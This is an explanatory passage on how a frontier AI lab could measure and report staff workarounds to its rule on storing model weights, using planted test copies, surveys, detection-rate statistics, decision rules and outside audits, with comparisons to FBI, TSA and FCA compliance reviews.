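Staff will know the lab's promises before the interviews start, so the number who refuse an interview is an early test of whether staff believe those promises. The FAA treats an unreasonably high number of refusals as a sign of "critical 'trust' issues" that an organisation has to resolve. The lab could decide in advance that if more than a third of the people it invites refuse, it will postpone the survey and find out what worries them.

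To check log coverage, the measurement team lists every place where someone could put a checkpoint, copies a harmless file to each one and checks that the logs recorded the copy. The team does this in June so that it can fix any unlogged drives before the quarter starts, instead of having to report a gap in October.

The interviews take place in July so that the lab can use the findings in its detector and survey. The team can improve its detection rules until the end of August, then run the final version on the whole quarter's logs, including the planted copies. Otherwise the detector would be better in September than in July, and no single detection rate would apply to the quarter.

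If the interviewers also watch people work, the lab should use what they see to explain workarounds, not to count them. *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, a 2022 US practice recommendation, gives hospitals the same advice about open observation of hand cleaning. The effect of being watched also varies too much for a single correction. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, a hospital study, nurses' compliance was 30 percentage points higher under open observation than under secret observation, but physicians' compliance was only 11 points higher.

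The planted copies need to be as secret as the lab can make them without deceiving staff about the programme. Local staff at US airports used to test screeners by having people try to carry prohibited items past them. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, told the Senate in 2016 that screeners did worse when a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports. The official pass rates had probably been too high, and the contractor's first results appeared to confirm officials' suspicion that local staff struggled to keep the tests secret.

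The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then changed its methods. As GAO described in 2019, local coordinators had to vary the time and day of tests and could not recruit testers from the airport being tested. Teams from headquarters repeated some tests as a check. Before testing began, another TSA office, which runs its own tests, wrote down the acceptable reasons for excluding a result, so that nobody could drop inconvenient failures later.

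The lab's coordinator should do the same, for example by excluding a test only if the volunteer never completed the copy. The lab could also have outsiders plant 25 of the 50 copies. But with 25 tests in each group, the two detection rates would have to differ by about 27 percentage points for the lab to rule out chance.

The analyst who holds the key identifies a person only when the gatekeeper needs to ask about an unclear session or the security team needs to secure a dangerous copy.

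### What the lab could tell its board

A real lab would not know that 40 people had used workarounds in 100 sessions. By the end of October it would have 60 confirmed sessions by 36 people, and test results showing that its detector and reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted copies. It would also have 18 yes answers from 300 people and 25 confidential reports, 15 of them about sessions that reviewers had already confirmed. Suppose one of the copies was a complete checkpoint on a laptop. The lab could defend this paragraph:

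> Between 1 July and 30 September, people opened 20,000 sessions on the systems that hold our model weights. We know of 70 sessions in which someone broke the rule by copying weights to unapproved storage. We estimate the true number at about 100 (0.5 per cent of sessions), and probably between 75 and 150. This range assumes that we detect 40 to 80 per cent of such copies; in tests we detected 30 of 50. From our logs, we identified 36 people who broke the rule, or 9 per cent of those with access. The true share could be about 15 per cent if 60 per cent of the people who broke the rule admitted it in our survey, and if those who did not answer were three times as likely to have broken it as those who did. We cannot estimate copies on devices that send us no logs. One known copy was a complete unreleased checkpoint on a laptop, which we secured the day we found it. Staff told interviewers that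 they used other drives because approved storage takes about three weeks, and our request records confirm the wait.

The 70 sessions and 36 people are the most reliable figures, because a reviewer or the gatekeeper has checked each case. The 60 per cent admission rate is the least reliable, because nobody has measured it. If only 40 per cent of the people who broke the rule admitted it, the 18 yes answers would mean that 45 of the 300 respondents had broken it. Of the 100 people who didn't answer, 45 could also have broken it, which would raise the upper limit from 15 to 22.5 per cent. A board member who asks about the 15 per cent should be told that it depends on an unmeasured admission rate and could be as high as 22.5 per cent if that rate is 40 per cent.

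The lab could not defend the claim that "99.7 per cent of sessions followed the rule". That figure comes from subtracting the 60 sessions with confirmed workarounds from the total of 20,000, so it counts every undetected workaround as compliant.

The FBI's searches of intelligence data illustrate the problem. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and FBI staff must follow special rules when they search the data for information about Americans. Lawyers at the US Department of Justice (DOJ) reviewed 9,089 such searches from the year after April 2024 and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices*, 2025).

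But the FBI's search system also had a filter that let staff pick out people who had been in contact with a target. The lawyers concluded that using the filter counted as a search, but the system had kept no record of each use. They thought most of these searches probably met the legal standard but had no data to check this. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for requiring warrants, concludes that the overall compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 "remains unknown".

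*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a newer rate of 98.9 per cent and labels it as covering searches that the FBI identified and the DOJ reviewed. The figure is defensible with that label, but people who repeat the figure can easily omit the label. The lab's equivalent would be "we confirmed workarounds in 0.3 per cent of sessions", which is true but should appear beside the detection rate.

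The lab also could not defend the claim that "only 6 per cent of people broke the rule". That figure is the share of respondents who admitted breaking it, and the lab identified 9 per cent of people who broke it from its own logs.

### Detecting change with 400 people

Suppose the lab then speeds up approval for storage and repeats the survey. If the true share of people who break the rule halves, while the number of respondents and the share of rule-breakers who admit it stay the same, the number of yes answers would fall from 18 to 9, or from 6 to 3 per cent. If the two surveys are treated as independent samples, this 3-point fall has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is about 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 2 standard errors before they rule out chance, and the lab would reach that threshold less than half the time even if rule-breaking had halved.

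With forced response, the same halving would amount to only 1.1 standard errors.

The surveys wouldn't be independent, because many people would answer both. This could make the comparison more precise, but the lab can't tell by how much without linking people's answers, which it has promised not to do.

Confirmed sessions are better evidence of change. If workarounds halved and the detector stayed the same, confirmed sessions would fall from 60 to about 30. If the events were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(60 + 30), or about 9.5, so the fall would be 3.2 standard errors. Workarounds are not fully independent, since someone who needs an unlisted drive once may need it again that week. If each person had two or three confirmed sessions, the fall would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is still more convincing than the survey.

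The lab has to repeat the planted-copy tests every quarter, because a worse detector would also produce fewer confirmed sessions. Fifty tests a quarter would probably reveal a fall in the detection rate from 60 to 30 per cent. They could easily miss a fall from 60 to 45 per cent, which would cut the confirmed sessions from 60 to 45 even if staff behaved as before.

Surveying over more quarters also helps. With two surveys before the change and two after, the same halving would be 2.5 standard errors if all four surveys were independent. The gain would be smaller if the same people gave the same answers each time. The lab should also avoid changing the rule, the storage and the detector all at once.

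The FBI could detect its progress much more easily, because it had more searches to check and more violations to eliminate. In internal audits, 82 per cent of 2,159 searches met the legal standard in the year to March 2021, and 96 per cent of 558 searches did in a later nine-month period. If both were random samples, the difference is about 12 standard errors. But the FBI had made several changes in a few years, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each.

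Interviews are still useful when numbers are small. If five engineers separately say they used the project drive while waiting for storage, and the records show that requests take three weeks, the lab has found a cause it can fix. After the fix, interviewers can ask the same teams what they do now. The lab also has a record of every storage request, so it can measure the change in waiting time without sampling error.

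### Deciding what to do

The lab should write its decision rules in June, before anyone has a result to defend. The thresholds below are examples, and another lab might choose stricter ones.

| Action | When to take it | Result this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the approved route | Half of storage requests take more than five working days, or people from three teams say they copied weights elsewhere because they were waiting | The typical wait is three weeks, so act |
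| Clarify the rule | There are at least half as many "don't know" answers as yeses, or two reviewers disagree on more than one in ten sample sessions | Nine people answered "don't know" and 18 answered yes, so act |
| Improve logging | More than 5 per cent of sessions have no device record, or reviewers catch fewer than 70 per cent of planted copies | They caught 60 per cent, so act |
| Open an investigation | There is evidence of theft, sabotage or deliberate concealment, even in one session | No such evidence, so don't |

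These decisions would be the same whether 9 or 15 per cent of people broke the rule, so the lab can repair the storage process in November without waiting for a more precise estimate.

A repair can mean changing the system instead of asking people to take more care. Some FBI staff ran searches about Americans and found ways to view the results without entering the written justification that the system required at that point. In 2023 the FBI began requiring the justification before staff could run the search, which eliminated the workarounds. It had earlier stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, which prevented most accidental violations. The lab could similarly make approved storage the default destination for saved checkpoints.

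But adding an approval step can create another delay. Several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that approvals for the most sensitive searches could take weeks or months. If the lab added a second approval for storage requests, it would have to track waiting times closely.

Clarifying the rule can remove many violations at once. The DOJ's lawyers found 66 searches about Americans that FBI staff had labelled as about foreigners, and one employee who relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. If most of the lab's unclear cases involve the same drive, the lab can add that drive to the approved list or tell everyone not to use it.

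Investigations should be rare. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI examined more than 800 cases of improper searches under its accountability procedures and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The process left some people waiting for months, so the FBI introduced a fast track for people with three or fewer violations caused by typing errors. The lab should decide in advance which cases it will close without an inquiry.

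After the security team has secured the complete checkpoint on the laptop, a senior lawyer outside the measurement team checks for signs of theft or concealment. If the lawyer finds any, investigators collect their own evidence and don't search the interviews or survey answers.

### What happens when the number becomes a target

Suppose the board reads that 0.5 per cent of sessions involved a workaround and tells managers to halve the figure. Staff could do this by using approved storage more often. They could also disconnect and reconnect more often, so that the same 100 workarounds were counted against 40,000 short sessions instead of 20,000 longer ones. That would halve the rate without making the weights any safer. The rate could also fall with no gain in safety if managers approved broad exceptions, reviewers cleared doubtful cases or people stopped making confidential reports. This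 is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of the same problem in teams that monitor for attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, judging analysts by how many alerts they process, or how quickly, can encourage them to dismiss alerts as false alarms instead of investigating.

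Even a target for the quality of measurement can encourage cheating. GAO reported that in 2018 the TSA began to judge airport security managers partly on whether local test results were close to those of the headquarters teams. This gives managers a reason to run realistic local tests. But if local results were better than the headquarters results, a manager could also be tempted to close the gap by warning screeners when the headquarters team arrived.

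Comparing teams by their number of violations would penalise those with the best detection. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK banks, asked 11 banks how often staff had broken internal policies on using unrecorded channels, such as private messaging apps, for business. The FCA's *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025) counts 178 breaches in a year. Three banks accounted for 131 of them, and three others reported none. The FCA warns that a high number may indicate effective detection, and that a low one does not necessarily mean the bank's system works. People at director level or above were involved in 41 per cent of the breaches, so those who would set a target may be breaking the rule themselves.

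Pressure to avoid violations can also make people avoid legitimate work. The FBI's count of searches about Americans fell from 57,094 to 5,518 in a year, excluding the unrecorded filter searches. Nobody has analysed why, and part of the fall may be a reduction in unnecessary searches. But several witnesses feared that staff were not running searches they should run. They mentioned paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline, which some employees called "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, though some had heard of reluctance from colleagues.

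Researchers at the lab who feared the copying rule might stop running evaluations that required moving a checkpoint, so the board should see the number of evaluations completed alongside the workaround rate. The board could reasonably set the storage team a target, such as two working days per request, because a shorter wait is useful in itself. It should also ask how many requests the team refuses, since the team could easily meet the target by refusing difficult ones.

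### What an outside assessor should ask to see

An assessor can check the lab's result without seeing the weights or a list of people who broke the rule. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish between reviewing whether a company follows its own framework and reviewing whether the framework is good enough. They suggest turning a company's commitments into specific controls that a reviewer can check, using evidence that ranges from organisation charts to staff interviews and monitoring systems. For the copying rule, the assessor should ask for:

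- the rule, the approved-storage list and the exceptions register, with the date of every change during the quarter;
- the written promises to staff, and the number of people who refused an interview;
- the measurement plan and decision rules, with proof that the lab wrote them before it had results;
- a list of every system and device that can hold weights, marked to show which ones sent logs and for how much of the quarter;
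- the coordinator's record of planted copies, including excluded tests and who knew about them in advance;
- a random sample of confirmed, cleared and unflagged sessions, with codes instead of names, for the assessor to review again;
- the survey questions, the number of people invited, and the total for each answer, including "don't know";
- the waiting time for every storage request, including those that staff withdrew or the lab refused;
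- the results of earlier quarters, and what the lab did about them.

The sample includes the unflagged sessions because a system can sort cases wrongly before anyone reviews them. The DOJ's lawyers checked every search that FBI staff had labelled as about Americans, but only samples of the rest. In one random sample of 498 searches, they found four violations, two of which were mislabelled searches about Americans. The violation rate was 0.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 2 per cent.

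The assessor should also ask who chose the quarter, the scope and the publication date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that AI developers can substantially influence all three when an assessment uses non-public information. A lab that chose its quietest quarter, when no training run was ending, could report a rate that was accurate for that quarter but much lower than usual.

The assessor, not the lab, should choose some of the staff to interview in private. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves during a review, but also cite evidence that people sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers. They recommend recording which files a reviewer opens. This would help the lab protect its information, but the lab should not keep a similar record of which employees the assessor talks to.

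Lastly, the assessor should watch an engineer save and move a checkpoint. The DOJ's lawyers can't use the FBI's search system themselves, but they sometimes watch staff use it, and have periodically identified functions that lead to violations. They could not have learned how often staff used the filter from the FBI's search logs, because the system never recorded it.
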